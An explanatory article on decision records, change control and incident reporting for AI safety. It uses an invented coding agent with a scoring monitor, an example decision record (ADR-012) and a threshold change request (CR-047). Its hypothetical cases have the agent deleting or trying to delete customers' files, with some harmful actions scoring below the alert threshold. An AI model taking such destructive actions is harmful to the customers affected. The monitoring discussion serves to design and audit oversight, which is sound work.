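# Architecture decision records, change requests and mandatory incident reports in AI safety engineering

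## What are decision records, change requests and incident reports?

Organisations that build or run AI systems keep written records so that people can later find out how a system came to behave as it does. Three of these records matter most for safety. An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short dated document in which engineers explain why a system is designed the way it is. A change request is a written proposal to alter an approved system, and it includes the reasons, the tests and the name of the approver. An incident report describes something that went wrong. Software teams devised the ADR, while the change request comes from configuration management, the discipline of controlling what a system consists of. Incident reporting is long-standing practice in safety-critical industries, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case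 studies from such industries to work out how it might operate for AI.

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and executes commands with little supervision. An automated monitor scores each of the agent's actions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous), and a person reads every alert at or above 0.70. The architecture decision record (ADR) would explain why the engineers chose to have a person read the monitor's alerts rather than approve every command. A change request would propose changing the 0.70 threshold. An incident report would describe an event such as the agent deleting a customer's files without anyone seeing an alert.

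### The three records

Michael Nygard proposed the ADR format in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post on the blog of the software company Cognitect. He was concerned about newcomers who find an old decision without the reasons for it. They can accept the decision blindly, which goes wrong if circumstances have changed, or reverse it blindly, which goes wrong if it protected something that nobody has tested yet. A new engineer at the invented company who finds the figure 0.70 is in this position. The figure might come from a careful measurement, a guess, or the number of alerts one person can read in a shift.

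Nygard wanted records only for "architecturally significant" decisions, those that affect a system's structure, its general qualities (such as speed or security), its dependencies, its interfaces or the techniques for building it. Putting a monitor between an agent and the outside world clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether setting a single threshold does, which is one reason a team needs a second kind of record.

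Another reason is that an ADR has no place for the authority or rule that settled the matter, or for a way to challenge it, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes in its comparison of several formats for recording decisions. The format captures a choice that the team made and may revisit, which is fine for choosing a database but weak for a safety control that the same team might find it convenient to loosen.

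A change request supplies the missing approver. It depends on a baseline, the approved state of a system against which people compare a change. The standard definition, in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *baseline configuration*, is a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on at a given time, and that they can change only through change control procedures. Much of that wording comes from Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues (2011), in *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems*. NIST's security controls, which Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-2* reproduces, call for new baselines over time as the system changes. If the invented company approves a move to 0.75, anyone who requests the next change has to justify moving away from 0.75.

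The writers of an incident report work backwards from an unplanned event. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of alleged AI harms, uses "incident report" differently, to mean a source document, such as a news story, that its editors attach to the entry for an event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain that several such reports may document one incident. An organisation's own incident report differs because its writers can consult internal logs and question the people involved.

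### Commit messages, logs and model cards

Programmers use version control software to store successive versions of code. Each saved change is a commit, and the programmer attaches a short message to it. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) advises its teams to store ADRs in the same place. GDS's *Documenting architecture decisions* says that version control records what changed, who changed it and when, while the ADR records the reasoning. The documentation for arc42, a template for describing software architecture, similarly says that developers can often see a decision in the source code but not the motive for it. A good commit message can give reasons too, but it belongs to one edit, and a decision to put a human reader behind a monitor may take dozens of edits to carry out.

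System logs record what a system did while running. Some have names like "decision log", which causes confusion because the decisions in them are the machine's. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) proposes a format for such logs, on the grounds that no single existing log captures everything needed to see how an automated decision came about. For purely machine-learning systems, the format records the authorisations around a model's output but not the model's internal reasoning.

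Investigators need both kinds of material. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) separates the technical context of an incident (what users and agents did, which permissions changed) from the organisational context, which includes design changes after release, documented safeguards and the approval process. At the invented company, a log would show that an action scored 0.68 one Tuesday morning, but not why the threshold was 0.70.

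A model card summarizes one trained model, usually including its intended uses and test results. *RAD-AI*, a proposal for extending architecture documentation to AI, attaches the card to the model's entry in a register and keeps decision records in a separate section (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026). That seems the right place for the card, because two companies could run the same model, with the same card, and give it very different tools and supervision.

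### Traceability and safety relevance

Traceability is the ability to follow links from a system's present state to the decisions, changes, tests and incidents behind it, and back again. NIST's glossary entry *traceability* defines it as a discernible association between two or more items, such as requirements, parts of a system, checks or tasks. The UK government's Project Delivery *Glossary* defines two-way traceability as the ability to trace forward, for example from a requirement to the part that meets it, and backward from the part to the requirement. NASA's software engineering handbook also includes links between requirements and non-conformances, which are cases where the software did not do what it should. In the invented company, tracing backward leads from the live value 0.70 to the reasons for it, and tracing forward leads from the decision to use a monitor to every later change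 and incident that involved the monitor.

Teams can't give every edit this treatment, so they have to pick out the safety-relevant changes. A change is safety-relevant if it could alter the chance of harm, its severity, or the chance that someone notices it. The last criterion is easy to overlook. Raising the invented threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 doesn't change the coding agent's abilities or error rate, but every action that scores between the two figures now passes without a human reading it. Because the definition covers possible effects, someone has to classify a change before its effects are known, which is harder for AI systems than for most software.

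### What can change in an AI system

An AI product contains far more than code, and a change to almost any part of it can alter how it behaves.

| What changes | Illustration | What identifies the version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model acquires in training | A further round of training on new code | Model name and version |
| Training data | Engineers remove a batch of faulty examples | A digital fingerprint of the dataset |
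| Rewards, the scores that steer a model during training | Short answers now earn more credit | The scoring rules and their values |
| System prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model | A line about asking before deleting files disappears | The full text, with its date |
| Default settings | The model spends less effort on each task unless a user asks for more | The name and value of each setting |
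| Tool permissions | The agent gains the right to delete files | The list of permissions |
| Monitors | An alert threshold rises | The threshold and the version of the scoring model |
| A supplier's hosted model | The supplier puts a new model behind an old name | The supplier's dated version, if it offers one |

In a "parameter change request", a parameter is an adjustable value or text, such as an alert threshold, a system prompt, a reward weight or a tool permission. Configuration managers use the word in this sense. NIST's glossary entry *configuration settings* describes settings as parameters of hardware, software or firmware that people can change and that affect a system's security or function, and Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-6* includes account and file permissions among the examples. Machine-learning researchers also use "parameter" for a model's weights,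 as in "a model with 70 billion parameters". NIST's project on security controls for AI treats model weights and configuration settings as separate components.

A company that depends on a supplier's hosted model doesn't control that model. Its team can record the choice of supplier. Code.mil's *Architectural Decision Record (ADR)*, a template from a US defence website for adopting generative AI tools, includes a field for how the model is hosted, with a public online service as one option. But the team may not be able to record what the supplier later changes in the model.

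Larsen and Moghaddam point out that an AI system's behaviour can change without new code because the data coming into it changes. Suppose the invented company's customers begin to use a programming language that the monitor has rarely processed. The monitor's scores may become less reliable while every setting stays at its approved value. Nobody would file a change request, because nobody edited the system, and a comparison with the baseline would show no differences.

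### Why small changes are hard to isolate

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) is the classic statement of the problem. It describes the difficulty of maintaining live machine-learning systems at Google and calls it "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper considers a model that makes predictions from inputs x₁ to xₙ. If the typical values of x₁ shift, training may alter the weight that the model gives to each of the other n − 1 inputs. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. No input is truly independent of the rest, because the model uses them in combination. The same principle applies to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection.

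Improving one system can cause errors in another that depends on it. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that takes its input from another system whose values are slightly off, and learns to compensate. When the owners of the other system correct the values without telling anyone, the model's compensation becomes an error. The invented monitor could fail in a similar way. Suppose its scores run low, and the engineers chose a threshold of 0.70 because the dangerous actions in their tests scored just above that. If a supplier updates the scoring model so that its scores spread differently, 0.70 no longer marks the same level of danger, even though the number in the settings file hasn't changed. A common defence is to freeze a version of the upstream system until someone has checked the new one, but this means running on an outdated version and maintaining several versions at once.

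The problem is worse when a model's output has hidden users. If one team's model writes its predictions to a shared file, other teams may build on them without telling the first team, which then can't know whom a change will affect. Configuration is another weak point. Sculley and colleagues observed that a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, and that engineers may treat testing the configuration as an afterthought.

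Taken literally, the slogan is too strong, since many changes have no noticeable effect. It also comes from engineers' experience with earlier predictive models, which differ in important ways from today's language models. Editing a system prompt, for example, doesn't change the weights. But the model reads the whole prompt together, so a new line about tone could affect how it treats a line about deleting files. The slogan is better read as meaning that the size of an edit is poor evidence of the size of its effect. Someone has to measure the behaviour, and Sculley and colleagues recommend doing so separately for different slices of the data.

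### Incident, near miss and hazard

In engineering use, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a safety rule. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard, the broader term, is anything that could plausibly lead to harm, whether or not an event has occurred. Public bodies broadly agree on these distinctions but disagree about what counts as an incident.

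*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. That harm must be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The paper classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as AI hazards.

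The AIID sets a different boundary for incidents. Atherton and McGregor define an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, and use "issue" for harm that has yet to occur or come to light. For an event to count as near harm, the system must have helped to create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something independent of the system must have broken the chain. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked.

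These rules can classify the same event differently. Suppose the invented coding agent tries to delete a customer's files, the monitor scores the action at 0.83, and the person reading the alert stops it in time. Under the OECD's definitions, this is a hazard. Under the AIID's, it probably isn't even near harm, because the monitor and the person reading its alerts are the safeguard, and they worked. If the monitor had scored the action at 0.64 and an engineer from another team had happened to notice and cut the agent's access, the AIID could treat it as an incident, but the OECD would still class it as a hazard. The company's own safety team might record both cases as incidents, since the agent broke a rule each time. Legal definitions of an incident are narrower still.

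Other sources also differ in what they count as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, includes events that only potentially cause harm, and that one proposal for mandatory reporting builds on the OECD's definition but also covers near misses. Sometimes there is too little information to classify an event under any definition. In one set of labels covering 100 incidents, the AI Incident Database lists 41 in which harm occurred, 15 near misses and 44 that are unclear. The OECD's news monitor uses language models to classify events. When articles about the same event disagree, it follows the majority, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An event first classified as an incident therefore becomes a hazard if two out of three articles describe a hazard. Counts of AI incidents from different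 sources are comparable only if their definitions match.

The wider definition is useful to a team trying to prevent harm because near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Automated monitoring will not fill the gap by itself. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. At the invented company, a dangerous action that scores 0.64 and does no damage produces no alert, so it enters none of the three records unless a person notices it and writes it down.

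## How does an architecture decision record work, and does it help?

In his post for Cognitect, Nygard argued that nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date. He therefore limited each ADR to a single decision and one or two pages of plain text. He asked engineers to write in full sentences, as if they were talking to a future developer.

### The five parts

The title is a number and a short noun phrase, such as Nygard's example "ADR 9: LDAP for Multitenant Integration" (LDAP is a standard way to look up user accounts). GDS advises teams to name the decision in the title, not the problem, so anyone scanning a list of titles can see what the team chose. Numbers run in sequence and the team never reuses one, so a mention of ADR 9 in an old test report still leads to the right record. Developers who start records at the same time can choose the same number, so Microsoft's *Design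 Decision Log*, a guide for software teams, suggests using the number of the related work item instead.

The status shows whether the decision is in force. Nygard's values are proposed, accepted, deprecated and superseded.

The context section sets out the facts that made a decision necessary. Nygard calls them "forces" because they usually pull against each other, and he includes political and social facts as well as technical ones. At the invented company, two of the forces are that the coding agent issues far more commands than a person can read and that some of those commands can destroy a customer's data. Nygard wanted this section written in neutral language. If the writer argues for the decision there, a later reader can't tell which facts would have to change before the decision should change too.

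The decision section begins "We will" and uses the active voice, which commits the team to something other people can check. For example, a team might write "We will pass every action through a monitor", which an engineer can test, rather than make an untestable claim that it "values oversight".

The consequences section lists everything that follows from the decision, including unwanted effects. *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs* (Dhar, Kakran and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a record from TTA Hub, a system connected with the US Office of Head Start. The team decided to build a new interface for outside systems instead of opening its internal one, and listed the drawback of having to maintain a second representation of the same data. Nygard expected the consequences of one record to become the context of later ones. For example, if a person has to read every alert, that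 person's capacity becomes part of the context for any later decision that would produce more alerts.

### From proposal to replacement

A record normally starts as a proposal. Microsoft recommends submitting it as a pull request, a request to merge a change into the shared files, so that colleagues can comment before anyone marks it accepted. *Architecture Decision Records in Practice* (Ahmeti, Linder and colleagues, 2024) describes a company whose guidelines also included the status "rejected", which keeps proposals that a team turned down on record. When a later record replaces an accepted one, the team marks the old record as superseded and links it to the new one. Microsoft's guide uses "deprecated" for a decision that is no longer valid, for example because the company has retired the system.

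Many records have no visible proposal stage. Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, examined 5,800 ADRs from 921 repositories (project folders) on GitHub, a code-sharing website. About 63% were first recorded as "accepted" or the equivalent, which the researchers take as a sign that teams skipped the deliberation ADRs are supposed to capture. That may be too harsh, because a team can argue at length without the record's status showing it. GDS, for example, tells its teams that they need not record a status for a newly proposed ADR, because the pull request already shows it. For a safety control, though, it matters whether the team wrote the record before or after building the control, because engineers who have already finished the work have little reason to write down a good argument against it.

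Once a team has accepted a record, the usual rule is to replace it rather than edit it. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's software engineering website, says that this leaves a clear log of decisions and how long each one applied. Version control would preserve the old wording if the team edited the file, but most readers open the current version. If someone edits ADR 9 after an incident report cites it, the report's readers will find wording that its writers never saw.

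*Record Sufficiency* takes a further reason from administrative law. US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds it gave when it acted, and they distrust reasons it gives later. A record written late may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from a rationalisation. Suppose the invented agent deletes a customer's files and an engineer then adds a warning about deletions to the old decision record. An investigator would conclude that the company had foreseen the danger and accepted it, when nobody had thought of it.

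GDS is more permissive. It lets teams clarify an accepted record, add consequences they discover during implementation, and replace the decision if nobody has implemented it and the reviewers agree. Once implementation has begun, a different decision needs a new record. A team could follow this advice for safety controls too, provided it dates every addition.

### Longer and shorter formats

Jeff Tyree and Art Akerman published a fuller template in 2005, six years before Nygard's post, with explicit places for the rationale, assumptions and consequences. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) attributes the popularity of Nygard's format to how easily teams can adopt it, but notes that the trade-off is less room to express decisions of medium or high complexity. Many safety decisions are at least that complex.

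Y-statements, which date from 2013, go to the other extreme and compress a decision into one sentence. One for the invented company might read: "Because no one can read every command, a monitor will score each action and a person will read the alerts, and we accept that some dangerous actions will score too low." This would work well as an index entry but leaves no room for evidence.

Markdown Architectural Decision Records (MADR) are about a page long and list the options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. According to ozimmer.ch (2022), the website of the software architect Olaf Zimmermann, MADR grew out of Nygard's format and Y-statements. It also has an optional "Confirmation" section. The Open Group's similar *adr template* has a "Validation" section, where the team describes how it will check that the system complies with the decision, for instance by a review or an automated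 test. Such checks are valuable for safety controls. For example, if engineers decide that every action must pass through a monitor, someone should regularly test whether an action can get past it.

### What a safety-relevant record should add

None of these formats was designed with hazards in mind. For a safety-relevant decision, a team should add the hazard it addresses, the assumptions behind it, the evidence for it, the rejected options, the remaining risk, and the events that should reopen the decision. This list is not part of Nygard's format or any other standard template.

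Several of the additions have precedents. Tyree and Akerman include assumptions, and JabRef's *Use Markdown Architectural Decision Records*, which explains the open-source project's choice of MADR, gives as one reason that "Implicit assumptions should be made explicit". MADR includes the rejected options. *Architecture Decision Record* recommends noting how confident the team is and which changes in circumstances should make it reconsider. The hazard and the remaining risk depart from these precedents. They require the team to state what could still go wrong after it carries out its decision, which is easy to leave out of a general list of consequences.

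The invented company's ADR-012 shows what such a record could look like. Every detail in it, including the test figures, is made up.

| Part | Text of the invented ADR-012 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Title | ADR-012: One monitor and one threshold for all agent actions | Nygard |
| Status | Accepted, 2 March 2026 | Nygard |
| Context | The agent issues thousands of commands a day. One person can read about 60 alerts in a shift. Some commands can destroy data. Customers will not wait for us to approve every command. | Nygard |
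| Decision | We will pass every agent action through the monitor. We will use one alert threshold for all kinds of action, initially 0.70. A person will read every alert and can stop the action. | Nygard |
| Consequences | Routine work continues without delay. No person sees an action that scores below the threshold. Moving the threshold affects every kind of action at once. | Nygard |
| Hazard | The agent damages a customer's files or systems and nobody notices in time. | Added |
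| Assumptions | One threshold suits reversible and irreversible actions alike. The monitor's scores keep their present meaning. | Added |
| Evidence | We tested 500 recorded actions, of which 50 were dangerous. The monitor scored 46 of the 50 at 0.70 or above. We did not count reversible and irreversible actions separately. | Added |
| Rejected options | A person approves every command: too slow. A separate threshold for each kind of action: more settings to maintain, and no data from which to choose them. | Added |
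| Remaining risk | About 8% of dangerous actions may raise no alert. | Added |
| Reopen if | The scoring model changes, the agent gains a new permission, or a dangerous action scores below the threshold. | Added |

The decision looks reasonable from the five standard parts alone, but the added parts expose its weak point, the assumption that one threshold suits every kind of action. A reversible edit and an irreversible deletion need the same score to get a person's attention, although missing the deletion would do far more harm. The test doesn't support this assumption, because if only five of the 50 dangerous actions were irreversible, the monitor could have missed four of those five and still caught 92% overall. The sample is also too small to justify the precision of "about 8%". With four misses in 50, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 2% to 19%.

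A reader could have suspected some of this from the standard five parts. But without the added lines, they would have had to find and ask the engineers who ran the test, who may have left the company.

### How often do engineers write down their reasons?

Studies suggest that ordinary software projects seldom record the reasons for their architectural decisions. In 2014, Wei Ding and colleagues surveyed 2,000 open-source projects to see how they documented their architecture. According to *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026), the survey found that projects rarely recorded their rationale because documentation conflicted with fast, informal development.

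ADRs were meant to make that work light enough to do, and they have only partly succeeded. In *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) searched GitHub and found that adoption was low but growing every year. Most of the repositories with ADRs used Nygard's template. About half contained only one to five records, which the researchers interpret as a sign that teams had tried ADRs without fully adopting them. *Context Matters* (2026), which puts the sample at more than 900 repositories, infers that many teams gave up after a trial. The count alone can't establish that, since a small project may make only five significant decisions. Where projects used ADRs more systematically, two or more people wrote them over a longer period, so the practice doesn't seem to depend on a single enthusiast.

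Dhar and colleagues attribute the low uptake to manual effort, poor tools, interruption to design work and uncertainty about what to write down. They have tested language models to reduce the effort. The uncertainty matters most for safety, because engineers who don't recognise a decision as significant won't record it, however easy the form is to fill in.

### Do the records help the people who use them?

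Ahmeti and colleagues introduced ADRs to two teams at a Swedish engineering and consulting company and followed them for three months. The teams maintained a system that 19,000 employees used, and had previously tracked decisions through a wiki, meetings and memory. At a workshop, the staff asked to extend Nygard's format with a section on the options considered and tags for searching.

On a scale from 1 to 4, the teams' average satisfaction with how they documented decisions rose from 2.5 to 3.1, and their average agreement that they had clear guidelines rose from 2 to 2.9. One developer liked being able to write a decision down and no longer have to remember it. However, only six people answered the survey before the change and nine afterwards, and the researchers themselves ran the workshop, supplied the guidelines and sat in on meetings. Three months was also too short to find out whether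 new staff learned the system faster, which was one of the main benefits Nygard had hoped for.

An architect in the study said that the hardest part was deciding whether a change deserved an ADR or was "just part of normal maintenance". Anyone who adjusts an alert threshold faces the same question. Ahmeti and colleagues conclude that teams need clear guidance on what to document. For safety work, teams can apply the test for a safety-relevant change, which ADR-012 clearly meets.

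Nogueira and colleagues compared five templates. Two of the researchers first scored each template out of 1. MADR scored highest (0.900), followed by Nygard's template (0.868), Y-statements (0.779), Tyree and Akerman's template (0.761) and the much longer arc42 template (0.370). The researchers then tested the top two on 33 undergraduates in a crossover design. One group used Nygard's template and the other used MADR to document a choice about connecting to an outside service. A week later the groups swapped templates and documented a choice of database. Because every student used both templates, differences in ability between students had less effect on the comparison.

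This time Nygard's template scored higher, with a median of about 0.8 against 0.7 for MADR. The probability that a student's score for Nygard's template would be higher than the same student's score for MADR was 0.82, equivalent to 27 students out of 33. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences within each pair of scores, gave p = 0.002. If the templates had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have arisen by chance in about two of every thousand experiments.

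The researchers gave a weight of 0.15 to whether students could identify the fields for the decision, context and consequences, 0.50 to a combination of the time they took, how often they consulted the instructions and how objective they found the template, and 0.35 to how strongly they would recommend it. Shorter forms have an advantage because finishing quickly raises the score. Nobody graded the students' records or tested whether another engineer could use them later.

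However, several students thought that MADR explained the reasons for a decision more fully and less ambiguously, which is what matters for safety. One who preferred Nygard's format for small projects would choose MADR for larger ones or for presentations to leadership. The experiment supports using a short format for routine decisions, but it gives no reason to omit the evidence or the rejected options from a record like ADR-012.

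None of these studies measured a safety outcome, such as the number or severity of incidents. Santana Junior and colleagues came closest by comparing ADR use with measures of project quality, including "code smells" (patterns in code that suggest poor design) and the time taken to resolve reported problems. The correlations were mostly small and couldn't show that ADRs caused the differences in quality. The claim that ADRs make AI systems safer therefore rests on reasoning about what investigators and new engineers need to know, supported by some evidence that people who use ADRs find them helpful.

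### Can extra fields supply authority and a route of challenge?

*Record Sufficiency* objects that ADRs have no place for the authority behind a decision, the route for challenging it, or the scope and limits of the resulting status. The paper proposes testing whether a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, work through it again, and dispute it.

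ADR-012 passes parts of this test. A reader can explain the decision from the context and the rejected options, and can see from the assumptions what has to stay true. But they can't tell who accepted an 8% miss rate, what authority that person had to do so, or whether the decision would cover a second agent the company launches next year. And an engineer who doubts the assumption about irreversible actions has nowhere to raise the concern.

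Some templates record who made a decision, but a name doesn't show that the person had the right to make it. SDC-Scissor's *Use Markdown Any Decision Records* (2022), a record in the MADR format, names the person who decided, one he consulted and one he informed. LLM-Coding reports that the current version of MADR, released in September 2024, has a field for "decision-makers".

The invented company could fill the gap by adding four lines. The first would identify the head of safety as the person who made the decision, under a company rule that only she may accept risk to customer data. The second would limit the decision to the coding agent, with the permissions it held on 2 March 2026. The third would clarify that the decision does not establish 0.70 as a safe threshold for irreversible actions. The fourth would allow any employee to challenge the decision by writing to a safety committee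 that excludes the monitor's developers and must reply within ten working days.

In principle, these lines answer the objection. Whether they work in practice depends on how people fill them in, and *Record Sufficiency* gives reasons for doubt. Its author, Amadeus Brandes, had devised a machine-readable format for decision records and tested how little a valid record could contain. Automatic validation accepted a record with all 19 of the important fields empty. A further check can catch empty fields, but not stock phrases. The format came with five example records on unrelated subjects, and all five used the same wording in the section on how to challenge the decision.

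Real records had the same weakness. Brandes examined 25 statements from a public EU database in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content. The database has a field for explaining why the content broke the rule, but 18 of the statements didn't explain this in any free text. One platform had typed the French word for "empty" into a required field. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its work, so the exact count is open to dispute, but he concludes convincingly that requiring a field gets people to fill it in without getting them to answer the question.

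A form also can't prevent dishonesty. Brandes rewrote one of his test records to make a disputed decision appear unanimous, and it passed every automatic check. Only a comparison with a log that the decision-maker hadn't written would have revealed the change. ADR-012 should therefore link to its stored test results as well as quote "46 of the 50", and someone outside the monitoring team should read it before the head of safety accepts it.

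The extra fields also take time, and nobody has shown that they lead to better decisions. Brandes wrote his main test cases himself and did no study with users. Many projects stop after a handful of much simpler records, so a company that required every field for every design choice would probably get a lot of stock wording. It makes more sense to require the extra fields only for safety-relevant decisions, which someone outside the team may later need to contest.

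## How is a change to a safety-relevant setting requested, tested and approved?

The invented ADR-012 sets the monitor's initial threshold at 0.70, so its engineers expected the value to change. Two public documents explain how an organisation should control such a change. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* catalogues safeguards for computer systems, including control CM-3 on approving changes and CM-4 on analysing their effects. NASA's standard for software assurance and software safety, NASA-STD-8739.8B, covers similar topics for software that can contribute to a hazard. Together they support most of the sequence below, though neither lays out a single numbered procedure.

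NIST wrote its controls for security and privacy, and has been adapting them to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) is an annotated outline of the version for predictive AI, and NIST has proposed others for single agents and for groups of agents. These versions are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. That covers a wrongly deleted file but not many other harms an agent could cause, so a safety team also needs NASA's questions.

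### Baseline, reason and risk class

A requester starts by recording the baseline. For CR-047, the invented company's request to raise the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, the baseline includes the current threshold, the version of the scoring model, the agent's permissions and the number of alerts staff can read in a day, because the threshold's effect depends on those last three. NIST recommends keeping earlier baselines, with their files and documentation, so that a team can go back to one.

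The requester then states the change and the reason for it. In CR-047, the reason is that the monitor raises about 418 alerts a day and staff can read only 150. The company therefore cannot meet its commitment in ADR-012 to have a person read every alert. NASA's *SWE-080*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, recommends a separate request for each change. If CR-047 also rewrote the agent's system prompt, nobody could tell which change had caused a later rise in missed actions.

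The requester then assigns the change a risk class, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. NIST leaves each organisation to decide which types of change need formal control. NASA expects a project to set levels of control and to name who may authorise changes and who may make them at each level. The invented company could let a colleague approve ordinary edits and reserve the full process for safety-relevant ones such as CR-047. A requester who is unsure should choose the stricter class. NASA warns that a change can make software newly safety-critical, and the requester may not see this until someone has analysed the change.

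### Impact analysis

Under CM-4, people with the right expertise analyse a change before anyone implements it. They read the design documentation to see how the change might affect existing safeguards, and assess whether the system needs new ones. NASA asks more specifically whether the change could create a hazardous state, make one more likely or more severe, or affect a control on a hazard. CR-047 clearly meets the last criterion, because the monitor is the control on the hazard.

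*Data Delivery Description Engineering Change*, a US government document for contractors, requires a hazard analysis even when the main purpose of a change is to eliminate a hazard. PPI's *Engineering Change Proposal System Safety Report (ECPSSR)* describes a table that lists the severity and probability of each affected hazard before and after the change. If the analysts find no hazards, they must explain how they reached that conclusion. AI companies would benefit from this rule, because it is easy to write "no safety impact" on a form without doing the analysis.

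We can make the comparison for CR-047 with arithmetic if we assume that the agent takes 20,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and that a person who reads an alert about a harmful action always recognises the harm.

| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Total alerts | Caught if staff read every alert | Caught if staff read at most 150, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
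| 0.70 | 18 | about 400 | about 418 | 18 | about 6.5 |
| 0.80 | 15 | about 100 | about 115 | 15 | 15 |

If staff could read every alert, the lower threshold of 0.70 would be better, because it flags 18 harmful actions a day and 0.80 flags 15. But one person can read about 60 alerts in a shift, so reading all 418 alerts at 0.70 would take about seven shifts a day. The company pays for two and a half, enough to read 150 alerts. At 0.70, each alert therefore has a 150/418 chance of being read, and staff would catch 18 × 150/418, or about 6.5, harmful actions a day on average. At 0.80, they can read all 115 alerts and catch all 15 flagged harmful actions.

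The break-even point is the capacity c at which 18 × c/418 equals 15, which is about 348 alerts a day. The lower threshold catches more harmful actions only if staff can review more alerts than that. The requester has to state the review capacity, because without it the approver can't tell whether the change makes customers safer. Limited capacity also complicates NIST's advice to use "the most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements". The lower threshold looks more restrictive, but with this number of staff it lets more harmful actions through.

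Under NASA's guidance, analysts should also consider alternatives. One is to keep the threshold at 0.70 and have staff read the highest-scoring alerts first. They would read all 115 alerts scoring 0.80 or above, then 35 of the 303 lower-scoring alerts. Those 303 include three harmful actions, so the expected catch is 15 + 3 × 35/303, or about 15.3 harmful actions, slightly better than raising the threshold. This is a best case, because alerts arrive throughout the day and staff who wait to rank them all can't stop any harmful action in time. The requester should still explain why the team preferred a new threshold to a sorted queue.

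### Criteria before tests

The team should write down what counts as a pass before it runs any test, because people who have seen the results can choose a standard that the results meet. It should also decide in advance what would make it stop the release. NASA expects safety staff to check that test procedures have pass or fail criteria and cover known hazards, unusual conditions and boundary cases. For an alert threshold of 0.80, the obvious boundary case is an action that scores exactly 0.80, which should raise an alert.

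CR-047 sets two pass criteria. The monitor must give a score of 0.80 or higher to at least 140 of 200 known harmful actions, and it must raise no more than 150 alerts on a recorded day of ordinary work. The stop criterion is met if the monitor raises more than 150 alerts a day on two consecutive days after release.

NIST recommends testing changes in a separate environment that resembles the live one as closely as practical. NASA requires acceptance tests for data and rules that operators load into a system and that affect its behaviour. That description fits alert thresholds and system prompts well. NASA also calls for retesting all safety-critical code after a change, in case the change broke something that used to work.

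The work needed to test a change depends on the setting. Moving a threshold doesn't alter the monitor's scores, so the team can apply the new threshold to stored scores. A new system prompt changes what the agent does, so the team has to rerun the agent, several times per task because its output varies. For CR-047, 180 of the 200 harmful actions score at least 0.70 and 150 score at least 0.80. The recorded day produces about 100 harmless alerts at the new threshold. The change comfortably meets both criteria.

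### Approval by someone else

The person who approves a change should not be the person who requested it. For selected components, NIST suggests dual authorisation, which requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change, and it advises rotating this duty to make collusion harder. It also describes software that blocks a change until the designated approvals are received. At NASA, a change control board votes on each request, and software assurance staff have a vote.

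At the invented company, the head of monitoring submits CR-047 on 11 May 2026. The head of safety, who alone may accept risk to customer data, approves it on 18 May. Her decision is sensible on the figures she has, because the change more than doubles the number of harmful actions that a person sees.

However, the 200 harmful actions in the test set included no file deletions, although damage to a customer's files is part of the hazard in ADR-012. The result of 150 out of 200 therefore doesn't show how deletions score. If harmful deletions tend to score between 0.70 and 0.80, the company has removed human review from the actions that most needed it. An approver who had compared the test set with ADR-012 would have noticed that deletions were missing.

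### Release, verification and closure

After approval, a team can limit the damage from a mistake by releasing the change in stages. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, describes one method, canary deployment, in *Implementing technology change*. The old and new versions run side by side, and the new one gets a growing share of the traffic, starting at perhaps 10%.

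A short first stage gives limited reassurance about rare harms. In the CR-047 figures, three harmful actions a day score between the two thresholds, 0.70 and 0.80. A 10% stage would include one of them about every three days, so a week with no observed harm would prove little, although the stage would quickly show whether the number of alerts was manageable. To find missed harm, staff could use the time they have to read 35 more actions a day on a random sample from that range. CR-047 does not provide for this.

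NIST asks staff to test a change beforehand and to verify afterwards that the affected safeguards are correctly in place, work as intended and produce the desired outcome. For an alert threshold changed to 0.80, this means checking that the live value is 0.80, that an action scoring 0.81 raises an alert, and that a person reads the alert. NASA's guidance is to close a request only after someone has verified and approved the implemented change and all related revised documents.

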